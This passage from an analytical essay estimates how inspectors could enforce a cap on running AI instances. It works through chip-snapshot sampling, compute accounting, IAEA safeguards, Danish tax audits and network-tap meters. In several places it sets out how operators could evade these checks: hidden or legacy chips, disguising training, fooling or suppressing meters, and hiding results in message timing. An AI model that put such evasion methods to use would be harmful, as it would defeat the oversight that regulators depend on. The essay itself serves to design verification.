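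- *a* is the number of operations that one accelerator can perform in a day.
- *T* is the length of the training run in days.
- *C* is the number of accelerators that the operator owns.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots that each accelerator takes in a day.
- *T*ₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

One accelerator can perform *a* × *T* operations during the run, so *H* ÷ (*a* × *T*) is the smallest number of accelerators that could finish the run. Dividing by *C* gives the chance that a random check picks one of them. The chance that an accelerator takes no snapshot during the monitoring period is e^(−*f* × *T*ₘ), so the last bracket in the first line is the chance that it takes at least one. The product of these two chances, *q*, is the chance that a single check finds evidence.

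The second line turns *q* into a number of checks, much as the IAEA's formula does. The factor *T*ₘ ÷ *T* makes each round of checks smaller, because a run that lasts several monitoring periods goes through several rounds.

Shavit's examples use a detection probability of 90%, 0.1 snapshots a day and a 30-day period. Under these conditions, about 95% of the accelerators in a forbidden run would hold a snapshot. The examples use Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3 is a language model from OpenAI, and PaLM is one from Google. The last two rows are projections for larger models trained the way Chinchilla was.

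| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Checks a year if the operator has 100,000 | Checks a year if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 120 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 990 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

(For the 60 in the bottom row, the equation itself gives about 45. The table seems to use a shortcut that is accurate only when the run occupies a small share of the accelerators.)

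Larger runs need fewer checks because they leave evidence on more chips. When the share of chips with evidence is small, the equation simplifies, and the number of checks needed each year is about 885 times the number of forbidden runs that all the accelerators together could complete in a day. The 885 is 365 × 2.303 ÷ 0.95, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.

This rule doesn't depend on the length of the run, so an operator gains very little by using fewer accelerators for longer. Shavit finds that making a run 100 times longer lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more accelerators for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the expected number of snapshots stays the same but is spread over more chips.

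He also estimates how many inspectors it would take to search the whole world for a training run the size of Chinchilla-280B. If the world had 10 million accelerators, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year. He assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, so the search would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

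Ten million was more than five times the world's stock of such chips in 2022. By Shiller's estimate, manufacturers now produce that many in about two years. If the forbidden size stays the same, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so 232 inspectors would not be enough for long. Shavit expects the most concerning runs to be those near the frontier, which also grow.

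The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2*H* operations. A snapshot from the first *H* operations doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before exceeding *H*. To enforce a limit exactly, inspectors have to set *H* to half that limit in the equation.

### From training runs to running instances

The same arithmetic works for a cap on running instances, although Shavit did not apply it to one. The figures below are an illustrative calculation for the invented register, which has 1 million accelerators with 20 instances on each.

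If 5% of accelerators run excess instances and every check of such an accelerator reveals the excess, inspectors need 45 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one. This is almost the same as the 44 visits needed when 5% of facilities were in breach. If inspectors have to rely on snapshots, the chance of detection also depends on how long the excess lasted.

| Accelerators with an excess | How a check reveals it | Checks for 90% detection |
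|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | 45 |
| 0.1% | Always | About 2,300 |
| 5%, for 30 days | 0.1 snapshots a day | 48 |
| 5%, for one day | 0.1 snapshots a day | 483 |
| 5%, for one hour | 0.1 snapshots a day | About 11,100 |
| 5%, for one hour | 24 snapshots a day | 72 |

Which row applies depends on how long an accelerator stays over its limit, regardless of how long any single instance lasts. If the extra instances last one day and nothing replaces them, the fourth row applies, and only 9.5% of the accelerators that ran them have a snapshot from that day. If hour-long instances replace one another all month, the third row applies, because any snapshot during the month shows an excess.

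By Shavit's standard of 1,000 checks per inspector a year, even 483 checks a month would occupy only six people. Travel would be a bigger burden. Forty-five accelerators chosen at random from the register would be spread across about 43 facilities, and 483 across about 280. Sampling accelerators therefore saves hardly any visits compared with sampling facilities, unless operators ship the chips to the inspectors. Checking 45 accelerators in one building would take only one visit, but it would miss the excess if the operators had concentrated it elsewhere.

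More frequent snapshots would catch brief violations, as the last row shows. Shavit wants few snapshots because the accelerators in a training run work in step, and thousands may have to wait while one takes a snapshot. Instances that serve separate users don't wait for each other, so a higher rate might be tolerable. Storing the snapshots would be harder. At 24 snapshots a day, the accelerators in the register would produce 24 million copies daily, and the operators would have to keep them until the inspectors chose their sample.

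A forbidden training run also has a minimum size, whereas a single extra instance breaks the cap. The second row gives an idea of how much inspection it takes to look for a small excess. At 20 instances each, 0.1% of the accelerators could hold 20,000 undeclared instances, or 0.1% of the cap.

A more basic difficulty is that instances of one model on one accelerator can share a single copy of the weights, so a snapshot of the weights looks the same whether 20 or 21 are running. Shavit writes in a footnote that inspectors could verify snapshots of a finished model in use much as they verify training, and he calls this case particularly straightforward. But this would identify the model without counting its instances.

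Inspectors could count instances only if the chip recorded each one's working memory, which holds things like the conversation in progress, and the firmware could identify where one instance's memory ends and the next begins. Even finding the weights is difficult for the firmware in Shavit's scheme, because different software puts them in different places. He suggests saving the program along with the memory so that inspectors can work out the layout afterwards. The weights of very large models don't fit on one accelerator, so a single instance leaves traces on several, and an inspector without reliable identifiers could count it more than once.

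### Counting chips and counting their hours

Other proposals also target large-scale AI projects, mostly under international agreements, but they differ in what inspectors would count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether chip inspections would be a greater burden than the nuclear inspections states already accept. He assumed a world with 2.5 billion accelerators and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Using a formula close to Shavit's, he calculated that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. He roughly estimated that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year in its inventory checks.

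The assumed stock is deliberately far too high. With 10 million accelerators and a violation that needs 10,000 of them, the same formula gives only about 2,300 checks. Baker's comparison is therefore good evidence that inspectors could feasibly look for large violations, but it does not cover small ones.

He also assumes that each check takes 100 accelerators out of use for a day. On the invented register, 483 checks would interrupt 48,300 accelerators. That is only 0.16% of a month's capacity, but the operators would have to pause or move nearly a million instances.

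Baker describes, as an illustration and not a recommendation, how inspectors could verify a declared stock of chips. They would ask to see a random sample of serial numbers, to check whether any chips had been removed. They would count the chips in the server rooms, to check whether there were more than the operator had declared. They would also compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms, and watch the exits in case someone carried chips out during the inspection. All these steps have close precedents in nuclear inspections. To verify how the chips have been used, which is a separate question, he relies on methods like Shavit's.

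In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose a longer list of checks. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the declared inventory, work out a data centre's total computing power, check that it uses only approved types of chip, and read the chips' activity logs. The researchers think inspections probably could not detect forbidden training without these logs, and note that an operator might doctor them. A cap on instances would require detecting the unauthorised use of finished models, which they leave to future work.

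In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat locating the chips as only a first step. They think countries could set up a register of chips and have inspectors count them on site in less than a year, if governments were determined enough. Data centres would then practise "compute accounting". Each would record the jobs its accelerators had run, and inspectors would verify enough of them for the operator to show that the remaining accelerator-hours were too few for a violation. One way to verify a job is to repeat part of it in a data centre that both sides trust.

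Baker developed compute accounting further with other researchers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the operator really run the jobs it declared?
- Did those jobs follow the rules?
- Did the declared accelerators run anything else?
- Are there undeclared accelerators?

A cheat will exploit whichever of the four questions the inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could each help with all four questions. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three are whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

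| Proposal | What inspectors would count or check | Access they would need | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Snapshots on a random sample of chips | The chips, and training records inside a trusted computer cluster | A test that forged records cannot pass |
| Baker | Chips, serial numbers and signs of tampering | Data centres, stores and chip factories | A private and secure way to check a chip's activity |
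| Wasil and colleagues | Serial numbers, logs and total computing power | Data centres, and chips that keep logs | Detecting unauthorised use of finished models |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips on site, then accelerator-hours | Data centres and cameras, and code if jobs are repeated | Telling jobs apart when the operator disguises them |
| Baker and colleagues | Accelerator-hours, and hidden groups of chips | Chips, cables, power meters or staff, depending on the method | Technical methods that a determined state cannot evade |

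Physically counting chips is close to existing practice, and the unsolved problems mostly concern how to tell what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Compute accounting could verify a cap on instances only if the accounts were very accurate. The accelerators in the invented register provide 24 million accelerator-hours a day. If inspectors can explain 95% of those hours, the other 1.2 million are enough to run 1 million instances around the clock, five times the 1% excess used as the test case. If the accelerators were H100s, the unexplained 5% could also complete the Chinchilla-1T training run in about 30 days. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of accelerators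 for months, and they warn that inspectors may be unable to tell small violations from statistical noise.

Even perfect accounts would leave a loophole, because an operator could run 40 instances at half speed on an accelerator that normally runs 20, if memory allowed. The number of operations would be the same, and every accelerator-hour would go to a declared model. Compute accounting therefore suits a law that limits computation for digital minds, but inspectors enforcing a limit on the number of minds would also have to know how many instances shared each accelerator-hour.

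### Old chips and hidden chips

Methods that rely on a chip's own records do not work on chips that keep no records. Shavit wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. A year later, Scher and Thiergart put the number of relevant chips in the millions.

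Shavit replies that old chips gradually become less important as new ones get faster. Scher and Thiergart would also fit existing chips with a small secure processor inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This would require finding the old chips first. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

Waiting for old chips to become obsolete works better for monitoring training than for counting instances. Developers of the largest models want the newest hardware and need thousands of chips with fast connections, but a small model runs well on a single unconnected old accelerator. At the invented register's density of 20 instances per accelerator, 100,000 forgotten accelerators could run 2 million instances, a tenth of the cap. Shavit points out that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it undetectably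 and run it on consumer graphics cards. Policing this through hardware would mean monitoring personal computers, which he rejects on ethical grounds.

The two-list estimate failed because of undeclared sites. Chip sampling has an advantage here because the inspectors' list would come from the manufacturers rather than the operators. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips as fine as those used for AI training. Shavit proposes that an international body count the chips as they leave these factories and record every later owner. If a consignment disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

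Sampling from the register gives hidden accelerators a chance of selection, much as the Census Bureau's separate address list did for houses missing from the census. Suppose operators have moved 10,000 of the 1 million registered accelerators to secret buildings. An inspector who asks to see 230 accelerators, chosen at random by serial number, has a 90% chance of picking at least one that is not where it should be, without having to find the secret buildings.

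An operator could bring the missing chip back in time for the check. Short notice makes this harder, and if the chip has kept its snapshots, they record what it was doing in the secret building. An operator might also claim to have destroyed the chip, so Baker proposes that inspectors watch chips being destroyed, or that owners be required to store them until they are obsolete.

The directory can't cover chips that a country makes in a secret factory or that left the supply chain before the records began. Scher and Thiergart note that lost chips are hard to find because they look much like other computers from a distance. They think a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. That threshold is twenty times the size of a facility in the invented register.

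### What an inspection would give away

Counting chips reveals little that a rival could use, but checking what the chips are running may expose the model itself. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a model's weights and code would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Sam McCandlish's objection about METR's review was a commercial version of this concern.

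Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors never need to see the operator's secrets. They first receive only fingerprints of the data. The operator later loads the data itself into a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the data match the fingerprints, runs the inspectors' tests and reports only whether the operator has passed. Operators who don't want inspectors in the building can remove a server's storage and send the rest of the machine to a neutral site.

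Chips with "confidential computing" could do something similar without a separate cluster. This hardware feature lets two parties put encrypted data into an agreed program that neither can spy on. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI, but they doubt that existing versions could withstand a capable attacker.

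Baker argues from history that states can tolerate a good deal of exposure. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and both let inspectors near sensitive equipment. This is persuasive for the location and number of chips. It is less so for their contents, because a country can acquire a model by copying it but can't acquire a missile by learning where it is.

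Enforcing a cap on instances could also put users' privacy at risk. If a snapshot has to include working memory, it may contain a user's conversation with an AI companion or therapist. A trusted cluster could count the instances and delete the remaining data, but the operator would have to store the snapshots until then, and each copy would be a new target for thieves.

### Chips that look alike whatever they run

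Accelerators can also run other workloads, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect that it was training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator allowed inspectors to monitor. Inspectors could press operators to open more chips to monitoring over time, but until then an operator could keep its extra instances on the exempt chips.

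Scher and Thiergart look for differences that inspectors could measure from outside. Inspectors could review a program's code once, record how much electricity the chips draw while running it, and later check that the pattern has not changed. Without the initial review, an operator might be able to disguise training as something else by running it 20% more slowly.

They also suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 accelerators, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This would make it impractical to train a large model across many groups, but each group could still run finished models that produce text. They consider this one of the most promising methods if the world needs verification soon, because it works with existing chips and requires no access to code. It would be useless for enforcing a cap on instances, because operators could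 still run as many as their chips can hold.

An inspector enforcing such a cap would also have to decide which programs count. The same model on the same accelerator might sort invoices in the morning and serve as a companion someone has had for five years in the evening. On Shiller's definition, only the companion is likely to be a digital mind. The weights in the two snapshots would be identical, and the power readings might be too. The companion would differ in its stored memories and months of past conversations, most of which were not on the chip when it took the snapshot.

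## Inspection visits compared with continuous metering

Inspectors check chips and buildings on particular days. Continuous metering uses instruments that record a facility's activity all the time, so an operator gains nothing by pausing its extra instances when an inspector arrives. But someone has to buy and maintain instruments at every site, and the instruments record only what their designers chose to measure.

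### Inspectors, cameras and seals

The IAEA uses both methods. It reports that 1,388 nuclear facilities and other locations were under safeguards in 2024. Its staff carried out 3,155 verification activities, which took 14,777 days in the field, averaging nearly five days each. The agency had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities and received 1,927 remote data streams from unattended instruments at 167 facilities.

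The most recent budget figures in Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation*, are for 2019.

| | 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards spending from the regular budget | €110.2 million | €142.9 million | +30% |
| Safeguards spending from voluntary contributions | €18.2 million | €20.1 million | +10% |
| Facilities and other accounting areas | 1,170 | 1,324 | +13% |
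| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 172,200 | 216,400 | +26% |

Cooley and colleagues call regular spending practically stable. It grew by about 2.9% a year before adjusting for inflation, but this growth doesn't show in their table of year-to-year ratios because the ratios are rounded. In 2019, regular spending was about €108,000 for each facility or accounting area.

Dividing the 2019 regular budget by the 2024 workload gives nearly €10,000 per day in the field, or about €45,000 per verification activity. The 2024 budget would probably give higher figures. These averages also cover laboratories, analysts, satellite images and the cameras, so one extra visit would cost much less.

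Cameras and seals save work by keeping an earlier measurement valid for longer. Suppose an inspector measures a can of plutonium and seals it in view of a camera. If the seal is intact a year later and the footage shows nobody opening the can, she doesn't need to measure the plutonium again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If both the seal and the camera fail, she has to repeat the measurement.

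Remote transmission also saves the trip to collect the recordings. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) adds that remote transmission gives early warning when an instrument is deteriorating. Unattended instruments have been especially useful in Ukraine, where the war has made some plants hard for inspectors to reach.

An inspection visit can turn up things that nobody thought to install a sensor for. A camera pointed at a door can't find a speck of enriched uranium or a room missing from the building's plans. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency collected 582 samples of nuclear material to check operators' accounts and 633 environmental samples, such as swabs.

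The instruments are also expensive. In mid-2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment, including computers and laboratory instruments, which had cost over €259 million. If we assume for illustration that the equipment lasts ten years on average, replacing it costs about €26 million a year, or 18% of the 2019 regular budget. The IAEA expects to need more money for replacements from the late 2020s than it has received for them in the past.

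### Did the instruments reduce inspections?

The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours.

A regression on the agency's annual figures from 1980 to 2022 points the other way. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while the other quantities in the model stay the same. This one relates the number of person-days in each year to the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, the number of remote data streams, voluntary contributions and the year itself. It also includes two counts of countries:

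- those with an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access
- those under integrated safeguards, a lighter routine for countries where the agency has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use

Each further country under integrated safeguards went with about 176 fewer person-days a year. Each further data stream went with about 2.5 more.

The direction of the first result is plausible, because integrated safeguards allow fewer visits. At power reactors, they let the agency check spent fuel once a year instead of every quarter. Cooley and colleagues say that ending routine quarterly inspections has saved several hundred days at light-water reactors, the most common type. But a saving of 176 days in each of the 69 countries under integrated safeguards in 2022 would total about 12,100 days. That is hard to believe, because it is more than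 four-fifths of all the days the agency spent in the field in 2024.

The regression cannot establish cause, because nobody assigned integrated safeguards or data streams at random. A country qualifies for integrated safeguards only after the agency has checked it intensively, usually for several years. Some of the fall in person-days may have come from the end of that intensive period. In the same model, each further country with an additional protocol was associated with a rise in person-days of similar size, which would fit this explanation.

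The model also estimates the effects of eight variables from only 43 annual totals. Most of these variables rose over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. The data include no figures for individual countries, which might have shown whether inspections fell in a country after its instruments went online.

For data streams, the most likely explanation is that the agency installs instruments where it has the most work. A big new plant needs more sensors and more inspectors, so the two rise together even if each sensor saves time. Inspectors may also have spent the time they saved on other tasks in the field. In either case, the 277 days could be a real saving even though the total did not fall that year. The result also depends on how the model is set up. Data streams drop out of the simplest version, and when the number of inspections replaces person-days in the full model,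 neither data streams nor integrated safeguards have a statistically significant effect.

The agency's estimate is not strong evidence either, because it depends on a judgement about what inspectors would have done without the instruments. Even if it is right, the estimated 277 days is only about 2% of the agency's current time in the field. A regulator of digital minds should therefore not budget as if meters will replace most visits.

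### Audits and automatic reports in Denmark

A tax authority can audit people's returns, which resembles inspection. It can also require employers and banks to report what they pay each person. This resembles metering, because the reports cover everyone every year and a computer can compare them with the returns.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested audits in an experiment with the Danish tax authority. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people from both halves. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, others said that half of the people in the recipient's group would be, and a control group got no letter.

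The first year's audits found under-reporting of about 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported, such as profits from self-employment, and well under 1% for income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported. Total evasion was modest because third parties reported most Danish income.

People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year than people who had not. The letters also raised it, and letters warning that an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters warning of a 50% chance. Neither audits nor letters changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

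The random assignment makes the effects of the audits and letters credible. The comparison between the two kinds of income is less secure, because third-party reporting was not assigned at random and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. However, having self-reported income predicted evasion much better than social and demographic traits did. The audits missed some evasion, such as cash payments that left no record, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income was probably higher.

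A simple model of deterrence explains the pattern. If *p* is the chance of getting caught and *b* is again the penalty as a multiple of the gain, cheating pays on average unless

*b* ≥ (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If one of the 400 facilities in the invented register is over its limit all year and an inspector makes 44 random visits, the chance of detection, *p*, is 11%, and the penalty has to be at least eight times the gain. If a meter has an 80% chance of revealing the excess, a penalty of a quarter of the gain is enough. Automatic reports left Danish wage earners very little chance of submitting a false figure undetected, so the threat of an audit had no additional effect.

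The Danish tax evidence is good evidence for metering, but only if the meter is independent of the operator. A Danish employer keeps its own accounts and has a reason to report wages in full, because they reduce its taxable profit. An operator that fills in its own log of running instances is more like a self-employed person reporting their own income. The closest equivalents to the employer would be a device that the regulator controls, or perhaps a customer who pays for each instance.

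Audits work better for income than they would for instances, because a tax inspector can examine last year's bank statements, while an instance that ran for an hour last March may have left no record. The letters that warn taxpayers of an audit would be easier to copy. A regulator could tell some randomly chosen operators that they will be inspected this year, then compare their declarations with those of the other operators.

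### What it would cost to meter a data centre

The most detailed cost estimates for metering AI data centres concern network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) proposes them for checking international agreements on AI, not for counting digital minds. A tap would record the time and a digital fingerprint of each message. The operator would keep the messages and give them to inspectors on request.

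Taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would be cheap, because little traffic passes through them. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 accelerators serving a language model to customers produces about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and each token leaves the building in a package of about 250 bytes. That is less than one gigabit a second, which an ordinary network card can handle.

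To be safe, Cankaya then assumes traffic 100 times heavier when pricing taps for a data centre with 200,000 accelerators. About 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each would cost $885,000. The data centre used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, cost an estimated $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01%. The $885,000 covers only materials, not installation, maintenance, or the people and computers needed to check the records.

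Taps inside the building would cost far more. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical links between accelerators would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost, depending on how deep in the network the taps are. For the links to storage, the main estimate is 0.3–0.5%, but a more detailed calculation gives 0.6–0.75%. These are all upfront costs.

The internal traffic is so heavy that inspectors would have to sample it. In Cankaya's example, the links from one unit of 256 accelerators to the others can carry 204.8 terabits a second, more than 250,000 times the traffic the unit sends to customers. Storing all of it would be too expensive, and storing only fingerprints of it would be of limited use, because the operator would still have to keep the original data or reproduce it exactly.

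Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every optical link at the chosen level to divert 5% or 10% of the light. A switch then connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recorder. The operator can't tell which link is being recorded, so any transfer might end up in the sample. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would require handling about 20 gigabits a second, and each unit would cost roughly $25,000.

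A meter of this kind also inspects at random, but on a scale of fractions of a second. If each transfer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being recorded, an undeclared job has to make about 23,000 transfers before the chance of recording at least one reaches 90%. A training run across many accelerators might make that many quickly. A small model that fits on one accelerator may never send anything to another, leaving the sampler with nothing to record. Also, many links inside a rack are copper, which splitters can't tap.

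For a cap on instances, the outside links may therefore be both the better and the cheaper place for a meter. An AI companion, for example, has to exchange messages with its user over those links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that fingerprints everything entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway also rewrites unused fields in the messages and evens out their timing, since an operator could use either to smuggle out results.

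Such a gateway makes the operator account for all outside traffic, whereas a list of internet addresses shows only that some traffic existed. But the gateway records messages rather than counting minds, so an operator could attribute two companions' conversations to one. It would also miss instances that talk only to each other, as any outside log would. Cankaya and colleagues say that their device does not directly prevent secret workloads and only makes it hard to get the results out. That may stop an operator from profiting from secret instances, but it would not protect instances whose suffering is the reason for the cap.

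Meters can also cost the operator more than their purchase price. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators can earn about $100,000 a day. If its traffic has to pass through an active tap and the tap breaks, the unit stops serving customers. A facility in the invented register has 2,500 accelerators, or about ten such units. At Cankaya's figure of $12 million per unit, the facility costs about $117 million, so outside taps at 0.01% of that cost around $12,000. The facility would earn that much in about 17 minutes, so an operator should care more about the taps' reliability than their price.

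### When metering is cheaper than visiting

For the invented register, suppose that a visit costs *v* and that metering one site for a year costs *m*, including a share of the purchase price. Metering all 400 facilities then costs 400 × *m*, and making *n* visits costs *n* × *v*. If the two plans detect violations equally well, metering is cheaper when

*m* ÷ *v* < *n* ÷ 400

As calculated earlier from the IAEA's formula, 44 visits give a 90% chance of finding a violation if 20 facilities are in breach, and 360 visits give the same chance if only one is. Metering all 400 facilities for a year is cheaper than 44 visits only if metering each one costs less than about one ninth as much as a visit, but it is cheaper than 360 visits if metering each one costs less than nine tenths as much. Metering therefore becomes competitive when violations are rare.

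These figures assume one round of visits a year, which favours inspection, and meters that never need a visit, which favours metering. Detecting an excess that comes and goes may require a new round every month. Meters break down, and someone has to check that the operator has not tampered with them or laid a cable around them. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the whole facility is under physical monitoring for this reason.

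If each metered site needs *s* service visits a year, the condition becomes

*m* ÷ *v* < *n* ÷ 400 − *s*

The table shows the break-even cost of metering one site for a year, as a multiple of the cost of one visit. Above that cost, visits are cheaper.

| Facilities in breach | Rounds of visits | Visits a year | No service visits | One every five years | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One a year | 44 | 0.11 | Never cheaper | Never cheaper |
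| 1 | One a year | 360 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Never cheaper |
| 20 | One a month | 528 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| 1 | One a month | 4,320 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 9.8 |

Even servicing each meter just once every five years takes 80 visits a year, nearly twice the 44 that the meters were meant to replace. But 80 visits are few compared with the number needed for monthly rounds in search of a single violator.

This rough comparison with real prices assumes that a visit to a data centre costs about €45,000, the average for an IAEA verification activity, that a euro is worth a dollar, and that taps last five years. Outside taps would cost a facility about $2,300 a year in materials, which is below the limit of about $5,000 for the 44-visit case, although labour and service visits could easily reverse the result. Internal taps would cost between $47,000 and $350,000 a year. Even the cheapest would be too expensive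 to replace a single annual round of 360 visits, for which the limit is about $41,000. The most expensive would still cost less than monthly rounds in search of one violator, for which the limit is $486,000.

Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year suggests that visits to data centres might cost much less than the IAEA average. If so, every limit would fall in proportion.

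The calculation also assumes that inspections and metering detect instances equally well, which they would not. A meter covers the whole year, while a visit in March provides no evidence about April. But an inspector can look for instances that exchange no messages with the outside world, which a tap on external traffic cannot detect.

### Letting meters choose where to visit

A regulator could use cheap meters at every site to decide where to send inspectors. The meters would only have to flag sites that look unusual, not prove a violation. Danish tax officials similarly use computer-generated flags to select returns for audit.

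Suppose that one of the 400 facilities is in breach, and that a meter flags a facility in breach 80% of the time and a compliant one 5% of the time. On average, the meters flag about 20 compliant facilities. An inspector who visits every flagged facility makes about 21 visits and, if she always recognises an excess, has an 80% chance of finding the violator. She would need 320 random visits for the same chance. If the regulator makes the meters more sensitive, so that they flag 95% of facilities in breach and 20% of compliant ones, she has a 95% chance with about 81 visits, compared with 380 random visits.

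The meters would save much less if violations were common. With 20 facilities in breach, the first type of meter flags about 16 of them and 19 honest ones. Four visits to randomly chosen flagged sites then give a 90% chance of finding at least one violation. This saves 40 of the 44 visits, but the regulator has to pay for 400 meters, so each meter can cost no more per year than a tenth of a visit.

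If visits went only to flagged sites, an operator that could fool its meter would be safe. Suppose the inspector makes 44 visits, starting with the flagged sites and choosing the rest at random from the others. The chance of catching a single violator depends on what the operator has managed to do to its meter:

| State of the violator's meter | Chance that 44 visits catch it |
|---|---|
| Working normally | 81% |
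| Flags the site no more often than an honest one | 11% |
| Never flags the site | 6% |

The 11% is what 44 random visits would achieve without meters. The 6% is worse because false alarms at honest sites use up some of the visits, which benefits an operator that can suppress every flag. A regulator that distrusts its meters should therefore reserve more visits for random selection.

Meters can also detect violations in their own right. Jarman and Smith (2016), in *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, compare how quickly nuclear inspections and unattended instruments are likely to detect a loss of material, and show how to combine the two probabilities. If the two methods fail independently, the combined plan misses a violation only when both miss it:

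1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

Suppose monthly visits have an 11% chance of finding a violator each month, and a meter has a 20% chance of producing proof. Together they have about a 29% chance each month. Over six months, the chance of detecting a violator that stays in breach is 50% with visits alone, 74% with the meter alone, and 87% with both. The meter's figure assumes that each month brings a fresh chance. If the operator has permanently disabled the meter, waiting longer doesn't make it more likely to produce proof, and only the visits can still find the violator.

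Visits to randomly chosen sites can also correct the meters' total, much as a post-enumeration survey corrects a census. Suppose the meters at all 400 facilities add up to 20 million running instances. The meters at 44 random sites show 2.20 million, and inspectors counting there at the same moment find 2.24 million. If the meters are off by the same proportion everywhere, the corrected total is 20 million × 2.24 ÷ 2.20, or about 20.36 million. The inspectors have to choose these sites without looking at the flags, because flagged sites are not typical.

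The IAEA also expects to need both methods, and describes greater use of advanced technology and improved randomisation as key to effective and efficient safeguards. Random visits can also expose problems with a standard meter design. If an inspector finds a large excess at a site where the meter readings have looked normal for a year, the regulator has reason to distrust every other meter of that type.
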